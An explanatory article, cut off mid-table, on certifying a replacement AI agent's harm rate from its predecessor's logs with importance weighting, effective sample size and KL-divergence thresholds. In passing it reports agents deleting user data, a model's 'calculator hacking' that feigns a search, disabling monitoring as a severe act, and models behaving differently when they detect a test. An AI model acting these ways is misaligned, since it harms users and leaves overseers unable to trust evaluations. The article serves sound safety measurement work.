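# Certifying a new AI agent's behaviour from its predecessor's logs

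## What would it mean to certify a new agent from its predecessor's logs?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run commands, edit files or send messages, then read the result and choose its next step. Developers often replace these agents, and each time the old agent has a long record of real work while the new one has almost none. In statistics, using one agent's record to estimate how another would behave is called off-policy estimation.

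Suppose a software company has logs of a million tasks that its coding agent finished for its engineers. Nearly all went well, but in a few hundred the agent did something its user would have strongly objected to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The company now has an updated version of the agent, and wants to know how often it would do that kind of thing before letting it work on a live repository. OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026, when it prepared to move its coding agent, Codex, from a model called GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the checks OpenAI ran.

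The old agent is the predecessor and the new one is the candidate. Each follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every possible action in every situation. The rule uses probabilities because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. A trajectory is everything the agent saw and did in one complete run of a task, from the request to the last command. A log is the stored copy of a trajectory, ideally with the probability the predecessor gave to each action at the time. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) define a trajectory in much the same way in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*. They count only the model's own output towards a trajectory's probability and treat a tool's reply as fixed once the agent has made the call.

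A grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model, decides which trajectories are harmful. The harm rate is the share of an agent's trajectories that the grader marks as harmful, so it depends on both the agent and the grader. For example, Lin and colleagues score a malformed tool call as safe because it never reaches the environment, but a stricter grader might count the attempt as harmful. The threshold for harm can also change the rate a great deal. OpenAI grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and reserves level 3 for acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Its grader put 13.62% of Astra's test tasks at level 1 or 2 and 0.063% at level 3 or above. Astra's harm rate is therefore more than two hundred times higher if harm starts at level 1 than if it starts at level 3.

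### Estimates and certificates

A certificate is an upper bound on the harm rate that holds at a stated confidence level and under stated assumptions. It fails if the true rate is above the bound, whereas an estimate is a best guess at the rate and can be good even if it is somewhat too low or too high.

The Astra figures show the difference between an estimate and an upper bound. OpenAI took 54,218 old Codex tasks and had both Astra and Sol write a new final turn for each, a technique called replay. Astra drew 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol drew 73. Astra's count gives an estimated rate of 0.063%. The upper bound is a little over 0.083%, because at that true rate there would be only a one-in-twenty chance of seeing 34 flags or fewer. This bound accounts only for sampling error, not for unrealistic simulated tools, missed harms or changes in what engineers ask for. OpenAI offers the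 result as an additional signal about internal risk, not as a bound.

Those other errors can be much larger than the sampling error. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) compares forecast misbehaviour rates for several OpenAI models with the rates in real use. One behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so the forecast would not have worked as an upper limit.

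A certificate for the software company, written out in full, might read:

> With 95% confidence, the candidate's harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds for tasks drawn from the same stream as our engineers' requests in October and November 2026, and run in the production environment with the current tools and permissions. We count a trajectory as harmful if version 3 of our grader scores it at severity 3 or above.

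The certificate has five parts (a rate, a confidence level, the traffic, the environment and a definition of harm), and the bound means little if any of them is missing. People most often misread the confidence level. It describes the procedure, so at 95% confidence a company that issued many certificates this way would be wrong at most one time in twenty if its assumptions held. It is not the probability that this particular candidate is safe. The traffic matters because an agent can be harmless on bug fixes and dangerous on database migrations. The environment matters because the same command does more damage with an administrator's password than with read-only access.

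An agent can still cause harm even if its certificate is correct. The certified rate is an average, so when it is 1 in 10,000 overall, the rate can still be 1 in 50 on a class of tasks that makes up 0.5% of the traffic. At a million tasks a year, the overall rate also allows a hundred harmful runs.

### The figure to beat

The obvious way to certify the candidate is for the company to run it on *n* fresh tasks from the right traffic, in the right environment, and grade the results. This uses no old logs. Suppose the grader finds no harm.

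If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* runs produce no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the company needs about 46,000. If one run in the sample is harmful, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 runs to reach the same 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the runs are independent, so 30,000 runs on near-copies of one task would support a much weaker claim.

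Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) asked surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far. Drug-safety staff also use it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators expect an upper limit on a side effect's risk even when it never appeared in a trial, and that 3/*n* provides one.

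The number of clean runs needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so bounding its rate at one in a million takes three million clean runs. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that a harm this rare will seldom show up in testing before release and will almost inevitably appear afterwards. At a rate of one in a million, a test of 30,000 runs has about a 3% chance of catching the harm, while ten million runs in service would produce about ten cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its own replay experiments could measure.

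Williams and colleagues came close to publishing a full certificate, and their result shows how extra assumptions can loosen the bound. Before looking at the relevant data on GPT-5.4, they committed to the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of 0.00286% or more. They allowed a 5% chance of error and used a sample of about 700,000 responses. For a sample that size, the plain 3/*n* rule would give a bound of 0.0004%. Theirs is nearly seven times looser because they assumed only that their audit would catch a behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and because they spread the 5% over as many as ten unknown behaviours. These two choices in effect raised the 3 in the rule to 20. The audit found nothing new, but its data came from GPT-5.4's own users after release, and the software company does not have data of that kind.

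So a method that works from old logs must make the million logs at least as useful to the company as 30,000 clean, fresh runs. That target sounds easy, since the logs could lose up to 97% of their usefulness when the agent changes and still meet it.

### Why use old logs, and why doubt them

The strongest reason to certify from logs is that a live trial can cause the harm it is meant to measure. Lin and colleagues note that an agent may irreversibly delete important data, leak private information or transfer money to the wrong account. If the candidate's true harm rate were 1 in 1,000, a live trial of 30,000 runs would cause about thirty such events. Even a candidate with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would cause three on average.

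A sandbox, meaning a sealed copy of the working environment, avoids the damage but can be hard to build. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on servers, accounts and files outside the conversation, and Williams and colleagues note that reproducing all of this exactly can be infeasible. Models can also tell when they are in a test. When the same team asked GPT-5.2 to sort trajectories into real use and evaluations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional evaluations, against 5.4% of those from real use. If an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, its clean runs are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. The predecessor's logs come from real work with real tools, so this distortion affects them far less.

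Testing each new agent on fresh runs is also expensive. At ten minutes per trajectory, human graders would need 5,000 hours for 30,000 runs, and they would have to start again at the next update. A model can grade for much less, but the company still pays for every run. Old logs need grading only once and can be reused for each later candidate. There are cheaper ways to retest an agent, but they are much less precise. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose full benchmark was costly to rerun. By choosing questions adaptively, they cut a test of roughly 520 questions to 200 and kept the average error in the overall score to about one percentage point. That error is small enough for tracking an agent's ability, but it is a hundred times the harm rate the software company wants to certify.

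The main objection to old logs is that they record a different agent. To measure how quickly this matters, Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped coding agents partway through their tasks, rebuilt the working environment at that point, and let either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over early in the task, its first action differed from the logged one in 74–77% of cases. When the same model continued, this happened in 35% of cases for the smaller model and 6% for the larger. After an early swap, only 3–8% of the remaining steps in the old log still described a situation the new agent would have reached.

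I would expect a routine update to do less than this.

Gonuguntla's two models differed greatly in size (4 and 14 billion parameters), and she counted a differently worded command as a different action even if it had the same effect. Even so, one changed step alters what the new agent sees next, and its later actions then differ increasingly from those in the old log.

The users and tools may also have changed. People give harder tasks to a more capable agent, and developers connect it to new services. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor. Changes to the models' standing instructions may partly explain this. Whatever the cause, a harm rate measured on traffic from several months ago may be a poor guide to the current rate.

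### Reweighting the logs

Importance weighting tries to correct the logs for the change of agent. For each of its million logs, the company calculates how likely the candidate would have been to act in exactly the same way. It can do this without letting the candidate act, because a language model can compute a probability for any text it receives. A log counts as half a run if the candidate was half as likely as the predecessor to act as recorded, and as three runs if it was three times as likely. The harmful share of the reweighted logs is an estimate of the candidate's harm rate. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people answer, counting each one as several. But weighting can't add runs the predecessor never made, so the estimate would miss any entirely new way the candidate has of causing harm.

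The idea is far older than language-model agents, and its difficulties are familiar in other fields. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, describe its use in chemistry, where it transfers results from one simulated molecular system to another, and in climate science, where it helps to show how warming changed the odds of a heat wave. They conclude that poor overlap between the old and new processes is normal for long sequences of data. Some researchers avoid the weights for that reason. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem and instead uses a learned simulator of the candidate's runs.

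No AI developer appears to have published a release decision that rests on importance weighting, though a company could be using it privately. The closest published practice is OpenAI's replay of old conversations, which OpenAI says has informed its deployment decisions. Replay collects new responses from the candidate, so there is no need to reweight the predecessor's. Williams and colleagues mention a related method as future work, in which they would oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the skew.

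Companies outside AI safety already use such corrections for training, but they still run a live test before launch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a production system that records the probability of each action and corrects for it when learning from the logs. Its operators first try each new version on a small share of live traffic.

Some live testing remains useful even if the offline evidence becomes strong. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a rule that sorts proposed product changes into those to release, those to drop and those that need a live trial. When a team releases or drops changes on offline evidence alone, it doesn't learn how they would have done in a trial, and the evidence behind the rule becomes outdated. The remedy is to run live trials on a random sample of those changes.

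## How does reweighting turn old logs into an estimate for the new agent?

Suppose an agent clears disk space and makes one decision per task. It can ask the user what to do, act by moving old files to an archive, or delete the files. The predecessor asked 70% of the time, acted 28% and deleted 2%. Half of its deletions destroyed something the user needed, and nothing else it did caused harm. The candidate is more cautious and would ask 80% of the time, act 19.5% and delete 0.5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the company has 10,000 logs that match the predecessor's probabilities exactly.

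| Action | Predecessor's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Logs | Harmful logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Act | 0.28 | 0.195 | 0.70 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Delete | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 200 | 100 |

Each log's weight is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by the predecessor's. The predecessor's harm rate was 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Each harmful log has a weight of 0.25, so the hundred of them count as 25 harmful runs, and the estimate for the candidate is 0.25%. This is correct because the candidate would delete in 0.5% of tasks and half of those deletions would do harm. The company needed only the labels and the two sets of probabilities to calculate this, so it didn't have to know why some deletions are harmful.

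### The identity

The same calculation works for trajectories of any length. Write *P*(τ) for the probability that the predecessor produces the trajectory τ, and *C*(τ) for the candidate's probability of producing it. Let *h*(τ) be 1 if the grader marks the trajectory as harmful and 0 if not. The candidate's harm rate is the sum of *C*(τ)*h*(τ) over every possible trajectory. Multiplying and dividing each term by *P*(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

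Σ *C*(τ) *h*(τ) = Σ *P*(τ) × [*C*(τ) / *P*(τ)] × *h*(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over the predecessor's runs, since each trajectory appears in proportion to *P*(τ). The candidate's harm rate therefore equals the predecessor's average of *w*(τ)*h*(τ), where *w*(τ) = *C*(τ)/*P*(τ) is the importance weight. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied this classical identity to agents that make a series of decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models that give ranked lists of responses. It uses feedback that people gave on an older model's responses to estimate how often people would agree with a new model's first choice.

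### Why the environment cancels, and when it doesn't

A real trajectory starts with a task *x* and then alternates between actions *a*₁, *a*₂, … and replies *r*₁, *r*₂, …, where a reply is whatever the tools or the user send back. Let *D* be the probability of the task and *E* the probability of a reply. Every factor below may depend on all that happened earlier in the run:

*P*(τ) = *D*(*x*) × *P*(*a*₁) × *E*(*r*₁) × *P*(*a*₂) × *E*(*r*₂) × …

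The candidate's probability has the same *D* and *E* factors, with *C* in place of *P*. They cancel in the ratio:

*w*(τ) = *C*(*a*₁)/*P*(*a*₁) × *C*(*a*₂)/*P*(*a*₂) × …

A run of three steps with ratios of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.9 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.54, whatever the servers did. Nobody knows the probability that a build server times out or that an engineer replies "go ahead", so the method would be unusable if these probabilities didn't cancel. Because they do, the company needs only the two models' probabilities for each action. For a language model, an action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

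Precup and colleagues assumed that an agent's choice depends only on the current state of its environment. A language model seems to break this assumption because it reads the whole conversation before each step. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, show how to avoid this problem by defining the state as everything the agent has seen and done so far.

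The *E* factors cancel only if the candidate would work with the same tools and permissions. Suppose the company's file search used to return the first 50 matches and now returns all of them. The correct weight then includes the probability of each logged reply under the new tool divided by its probability under the old one, and the company usually knows neither probability. If the new tool never gives a logged reply, that run can no longer happen, so its correct weight is zero, but the formula still gives it an ordinary weight.

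A change in users is sometimes easier to correct. If database migrations rise from 5% to 10% of tasks, the company can double the weight of every migration log and multiply the other weights by 90/95. This works as long as the new migrations resemble the old ones. But it can't account for tasks that nobody gave the predecessor, or for changes in how people respond. If engineers trust the new agent more and approve its requests without reading them, the probabilities of their replies change even though the requests are the same.

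### Actions the predecessor never took

The method divides by *P*(τ), so *P*(τ) must be above zero. It therefore needs overlap, meaning that the predecessor had a non-negligible probability of doing anything the candidate might do.

Overlap fails if the candidate has a fourth action, wiping the whole disk, that the predecessor never took. Suppose the candidate does this 1% of the time and asks 79% of the time instead of 80%. Wiping the disk is always harmful, so the candidate's true harm rate is now 1.25%. The estimate is still 0.25% because the weight of a deletion hasn't changed and no log contains a disk wipe, however many logs are collected.

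One sign of the problem is that the weights average less than 1. Their average is the sum of the candidate's probabilities for the actions the predecessor can take, which is 1 under full overlap but 0.79 + 0.195 + 0.005 = 0.99 here. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, for single decisions, the expected average weight always equals 1 minus the candidate's total probability of actions the predecessor never takes.

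With 10,000 logs, the company could notice this gap of 0.01, which is more than four times the standard error of the average weight (the typical size of its sampling error). A rarer action would be much harder to notice. If the candidate wiped the disk once in 10,000 tasks, that alone would equal the harm rate the company wants to certify, but the average weight would be 0.9999, a gap of only 0.0001. By my calculation, the company would need about twenty million logs for that gap to reach two standard errors, and it has one million.

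Sachdeva and colleagues also show that the error is equal in size to the expected outcome on the missing actions. In effect, the estimator gives every missing action a score of 0. This is cautious when a recommender system counts clicks, because 0 is the worst result and the error makes a new policy look worse than it is. With harm labels, 0 means harmless, so the error makes the candidate look safer than it is.

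The company could reverse the error by counting safe runs instead. It would subtract the weighted average of 1 − *h*(τ) from 1, which treats every unseen action as harmful. In the example this gives 1 − 0.9875 = 1.25%, the correct rate. But thousands of safe logs now contribute sampling error, so the standard error rises from about 0.025 to 0.23 percentage points. Even with a million logs it would be about 0.023 points, more than twice the rate of 1 in 10,000 that the company hopes to certify.

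Another remedy is to stop the candidate from taking any action the predecessor could not have taken, which guarantees overlap. But Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the old policy must then run alongside the new one at every decision. The restriction also performed poorly in their experiments, probably because it ruled out many of the best actions.

Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so overlap usually holds in the strict sense. A common sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens breaks it. Even with overlap, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that near-zero probabilities under the old policy can make the variance enormous. Suppose the predecessor would wipe the disk once in 100 million tasks, and the candidate once in a hundred. Wiping the disk then has a weight of a million. There is a 99% chance that it appears nowhere in a million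 logs, in which case the estimate misses it. If it appears once, that single log adds 100 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. The estimate would be correct on average over many such sets of logs, but the company has only one set.

### Probabilities, labels and held-out logs

The weights are only as accurate as the predecessor's probabilities. Precup and colleagues warned that these may be unknown for complex agents. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes that the result may be biased if the company has to estimate them. The risk of bias is greatest when the predecessor used information missing from the logs.

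Suppose half of all tasks involve scratch folders, which are safe to delete, and half involve live folders, which are not. The predecessor saw a tag that told them apart, and it deleted in 3.8% of scratch tasks and 0.2% of live ones, or 2% overall. The candidate can't see the tag and deletes in 2% of tasks of either kind. Because the logs don't include the tag, both agents seem equally likely to delete in any task, so the company gives every deletion a weight of 1 and estimates a harm rate of 0.1%. The true rate is 1%. With the tag, the company would have given each live deletion a weight of 10 and estimated the rate correctly.

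*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that the average weight is still 1 in cases like this, so the check that detects missing actions can't detect this problem. In the paper's simulation of a recommender system with two million logged choices, an estimator that wasn't given the user's type picked the worse of two policies unless the old policy had chosen almost at random.

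The labels must mean the same thing for both agents. If the grader that labelled the logs allowed some deletions, but the certificate's grader counts every deletion as harmful, the example has 200 harmful logs instead of 100, and the estimate doubles to 0.5%. The company can fix this by regrading the stored logs, provided they contain enough detail. Labels are harder to correct when harms surface late. If a user discovers a missing backup three weeks after the run, the log may still be labelled harmless.

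Jiang and Li also require that the candidate not depend on the logs used to evaluate it. AI developers could easily break this condition, because they often train a new model on the old one's logs. If they train the candidate to avoid the hundred harmful deletions in the logs, it may give those exact actions almost no probability. The estimated harm rate would then fall to nearly zero, even though the candidate might still delete the wrong files on new tasks. To prevent this, the company can set aside a random part of the logs before training and use only that part for the estimate.

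### Three ways to average

The ordinary estimator is the plain average from the start of this section, known in survey sampling as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

Ordinary estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢhᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of logs, and *i* labels each one. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples of logs would equal the candidate's true harm rate, *H*. Its variance is (*M* − *H*²)/*n*, where *M* is the predecessor's average of *w*²*h*. Because the weights are squared, a few very large ones can dominate the variance.

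In the original three-action example the variance is small, with a standard error of about 0.025 percentage points on an estimate of 0.25%. A live test of the candidate on 10,000 fresh tasks would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, twice as large. The old logs give a more precise estimate because they contain 100 harmful runs, while the live test would produce only about 25. Matching that precision would take about 40,000 fresh runs.

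The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logs:

Self-normalised estimate = Σ *wᵢhᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

This estimate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the ordinary one can exceed 1. Precup and colleagues explain that it is often more stable because a very large weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which reduces its effect. The estimator is biased in small samples. With a single log, the weight cancels and the estimate is that log's label, so on average it gives the predecessor's harm rate, not the candidate's. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and with thousands of logs and moderate weights it is negligible compared with the sampling error.

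Jiang and Li describe the self-normalised estimator as having lower variance than the ordinary one. It usually does, but *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that this is not always true. In the disk example, the self-normalised estimator's variance is about 1.6% higher. Dividing by the total weight helps when errors in the numerator and denominator move together. When harm is rare, the error in the numerator comes from a hundred logs and the error in the denominator from ten thousand, so the two are only weakly correlated.

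Self-normalising can also hide actions that are missing from the logs. When the candidate sometimes wipes the disk, the estimate becomes 0.25%/0.99, or about 0.253%, as if the unseen action were no more harmful than the rest. The normalised weights always add up to 1, so the company has to check the raw weights to detect that an action is missing.

The per-decision estimator uses the order of events within a run. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder at its first step, with a ratio of 0.25, and then writes two messages with ratios of 1.2 and 1.5. The weight of the full trajectory is 0.45. But the messages came after the harm and could not have changed it, so the per-decision estimator stops at 0.25. Let *hᵢₜ* be 1 if run *i* first causes harm at step *t*, and let *Wᵢₜ* be the product of the ratios up to that step:

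Per-decision estimate = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₜ* *Wᵢₜhᵢₜ*

This estimator is unbiased too, as Precup and colleagues proved, because later ratios average 1 whatever happened earlier. They add noise without changing the expected result.

Leaving out the later ratios usually lowers the variance, though not for every kind of outcome. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) proves that leaving them out never raises the variance of any single term in the sum, but notes that correlations between the terms can outweigh the gain. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) guarantees an improvement only under a condition on those correlations. The harm rate avoids this problem because a run can have only one first harmful step. At most one term per run is therefore above zero, so the per-decision estimate can't have a higher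 variance than the ordinary one.

Later ratios can be dropped only if the grader can tell when the harm happened and nothing later in the run can undo it. If the agent could restore the folder from a backup and earn a harmless label, the ratios for the later steps must stay in. Dropping ratios also helps little when harm tends to come near the end of a run, because few ratios remain after it. The per-decision estimator also has a self-normalised version, which Jiang and Li call the most practical choice in this family. They then combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, which gives a doubly robust estimator.

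### How many fresh runs are the logs worth?

The effective sample size condenses a set of weights into one number. Suppose *n* measurements all have the same variance, σ². Their weighted average has a variance of σ² Σ*wᵢ*² / (Σ*wᵢ*)², and a plain average of *m* measurements has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²

In the three-action example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 10,513. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 10,513 ≈ 9,512, or about 95% of the logs. It would equal the total number of logs if all the weights were equal, and would be close to one log if a single log had nearly all the weight.

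But the logs were as informative as about 40,000 fresh runs for estimating this harm, not 9,512. The formula contains no harm labels, so it gives the same answer for every kind of harm. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula and shows that the labels drop out when the outcomes are assumed to be unrelated to the weights. In the example they are closely related, since every harmful log has a weight of 0.25 and most harmless ones have a weight above 1.

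The formula can also overstate how informative the logs are. If the candidate deleted 6% of the time, acted 28% of the time and asked 66% of the time, the effective sample size would be about 9,240, but the logs would be only as useful for estimating harm as about 3,300 fresh runs. When the candidate sometimes wipes the disk, the effective sample size is still about 95% of the number of logged runs, even though the estimate misses four-fifths of the harm.

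Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications use the formula, and they doubt that it is even a reasonable approximation. They object partly because its value always lies between 1 and *n*, so it can't show that an estimator has infinite variance, or that old logs are more informative than fresh runs, as in the first example. They suggest multiplying each weight by the outcome before applying the formula. For harm labels, this means using only the harmful logs. In that example, all 100 harmful logs have the same weight, so the result is 100. This can be compared directly with the 25 harmful runs expected from a live test of the same size.

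The standard formula still gives a rough idea of how different the two agents can be. When the weights average 1, it divides *n* by one plus the variance of the weights. The software company's million logs would therefore match at least 30,000 fresh runs if that variance stayed below about 32. In the disk example, which has only one decision, the variance is 0.05.

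## How fast does the variance grow, and which harms suffer most?

The disk-cleaning agent made one decision per task, and its weights all fell between 0.25 and 1.14. A coding agent may make hundreds of decisions in a run, and each one multiplies the weight by another ratio. If the two disk agents repeatedly faced the same choice between asking, acting and deleting, their squared weight would average 1.05 after one decision, about 33 after 70 decisions and about a million after 276. The effective sample size is roughly the number of logs divided by this average. At 70 decisions, a million logs would be equivalent to about 30,000 fresh runs, the company's target. At 276 decisions, they would be equivalent to about one.

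### Why small differences multiply

Under full overlap, the ratio at each step averages 1 over the predecessor's choices. The squared ratio averages 1 plus the ratio's variance, so its average exceeds 1 whenever the two agents differ. If the squared ratio averages *s* in every situation, the squared weight of a run of *T* steps averages *s*ᵀ.

The growth is slow at first. Suppose the predecessor picks one of two words with equal probability at each token, while the candidate picks them with probabilities of 51.6% and 48.4%. The squared ratio then averages 1.001, and over longer runs the squared weight averages

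1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 after 1,000 tokens

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000 after 10,000 tokens

A million logs of the shorter kind are worth about 370,000 fresh runs. A million of the longer kind are worth about 46.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem; the horizon is the number of steps in a run. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* proves that, under mild conditions, the ordinary estimator's variance grows exponentially with the horizon. It also proves that a typical logged run's weight shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, even though the weights average 1. In the two-word example, the median weight at 10,000 tokens is about 0.007. About 6% of the logs account for 94% of the total weight, and fewer than 0.1% together account for half.

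Length alone does not increase the variance. If the agents differ at only one step, the ratio is 1 at every other step, so ten thousand more tokens leave the variance unchanged. The per-decision estimator also reduces variance when harm comes early, but its variance can still grow exponentially if harm remains reasonably likely late in a run.

AI developers face the same problem in training because they often update a model on text from a slightly older version. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the variance of a response's weight grows exponentially with the response's length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) reports that the weights can span several orders of magnitude on long agent runs. Real ratios can also be more uneven than a bell curve would suggest. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement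 Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) found that the effective sample size fell below half after 11 training steps, three steps earlier than a bell-curve model predicted.

One remedy in training is to replace the weight with the geometric mean of the token ratios. A run of 10,000 tokens whose ratios all equal 1.0005 has a weight of 148, which the geometric mean reduces to 1.0005. Shen and colleagues object that this biases the estimator, because a short run and a long one get the same weight if their token ratios are alike. Training on a biased estimate may still improve a model, but the estimate can't support a certificate unless someone can show how large the bias might be.

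### How many logs are enough?

The usual measure of how far the candidate has moved from the predecessor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the candidate's own runs, of the natural logarithm of the weight:

KL = Σ *C*(τ) ln[*C*(τ)/*P*(τ)]

The divergence, measured in nats, is zero only if the two agents behave identically. It adds up over successive tokens, so an average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens.

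Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that the method needs about exp(KL) logs. With exp(KL + *t*) logs, the expected error shrinks as *t* grows. With only exp(KL − *t*), even the average weight, whose correct value is 1, will probably come out too low. The threshold is sharper when the log weights of the candidate's runs cluster more tightly around their average.

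| KL per token | KL over 10,000 tokens | Logs needed, roughly | Longest run for which a million logs reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 10 nats | 22,000 | 13,800 tokens |
| 0.004 nats | 40 nats | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 3,450 tokens |
| 0.01 nats | 100 nats | 3 × 10⁴³ | 1,380 tokens |

If every token were a choice between two words that the old agent picked equally often, a difference of 0.001 nats would mean that the new agent picked one of them about 52% of the time, and 0.01 nats would mean about 57%. The smaller difference needs about *e*¹⁰ logs, and the larger needs about *e*¹⁰⁰, far more than anyone could collect.

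Even the first row is only a minimum. With a shift of that kind, the log weights have a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, so the threshold is far from sharp. A million logs is 45 times the threshold, yet about 40% of the candidate's runs would have weights above a level that only one of those logs, on average, would exceed.

The middle row is close to a measured case. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that, after the first few tokens, some fine-tuned versions of a reasoning model stayed within about 0.004 nats per token of the original. The true gap may have been larger, because the test text was sampled without the least likely tokens, which lowers the measured figure. The test also averaged over the original model's text instead of the fine-tuned model's, but the two averages are similar when the changes are small.

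Averaging the change over all tokens can hide where it occurred. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a language model with two versions trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. More than 83% of token positions were almost unchanged in one version, and more than 98% in the other. But when the team replaced a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices, performance fell to the original model's level. If 98% of a 10,000-token run is unchanged and each of the other 200 tokens contributes 0.5 nats, the total is still 100 nats.

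The average squared weight sets a stricter requirement. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that a sample much larger than this average is enough for an accurate estimate, whatever the grader's labels, and that a much smaller sample can give a large error for some labels. The average squared weight is at least exp(KL), as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) points out, and can be far larger. In the two-word example with a squared ratio of 1.001, the KL divergence over 10,000 tokens is 5 nats, so the KL threshold is only 148 logs, while the average squared weight is 22,000. Sanz-Alonso argues that low variance is sufficient for success but not necessary, because a few rare samples can inflate the variance of an estimate that is nearly always good. The company could use the KL threshold to rule the method out quickly,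 but passing it wouldn't show that the estimate is precise.

The KL divergence is an average over the candidate's behaviour, so the company needs runs from the candidate to estimate it. A few hundred sandboxed runs, with each run's probability computed under both models, would often give a reasonable estimate, because taking logarithms keeps extreme weights from dominating the average.

### Why rare harms follow a different rule

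These results can mislead when harm is rare. In the original disk example, the KL divergence is about 0.03 nats, so the threshold is about one log. One log will almost certainly be harmless and give an estimate of zero. That estimate is within 0.25 percentage points of the true rate, which counts as accurate under the general theorem but is useless for certification. The guarantee from Sanz-Alonso and Wang is instead too conservative. Even if the two agents were identical, the company would need 1.6 billion logs to bring the guarantee's limit on the typical error down to half of 1 in 10,000.

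A better rule starts from the variance of the ordinary estimator, (*M* − *H*²)/*n*, where *H* is the candidate's harm rate and *M* is the predecessor's average of *w*²*h*. Because *P*(τ)*w*(τ) = *C*(τ),

*M* = Σ *P*(τ) *w*(τ)² *h*(τ) = Σ *C*(τ) *w*(τ) *h*(τ) = *H* × *A*

Here *A* is the candidate's average weight over its own harmful trajectories. The variance from *n* logs is therefore *H*(*A* − *H*)/*n*, while the variance from *m* fresh runs of the candidate is *H*(1 − *H*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

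*n*/*m* = (*A* − *H*)/(1 − *H*) ≈ *A*

The approximation holds when *H* is small compared with both *A* and 1. The company then needs *A* old logs to replace each fresh run. In the disk example *A* is 0.25, so 10,000 logs matched about 40,000 fresh runs.

If all the harmful trajectories have the same weight, *A* is the candidate's harm rate divided by the predecessor's. The table applies this to four invented kinds of harm in the software company's million logs.

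| Harm | Predecessor, per million runs | Candidate, per million runs | *A* | Fresh runs that a million logs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
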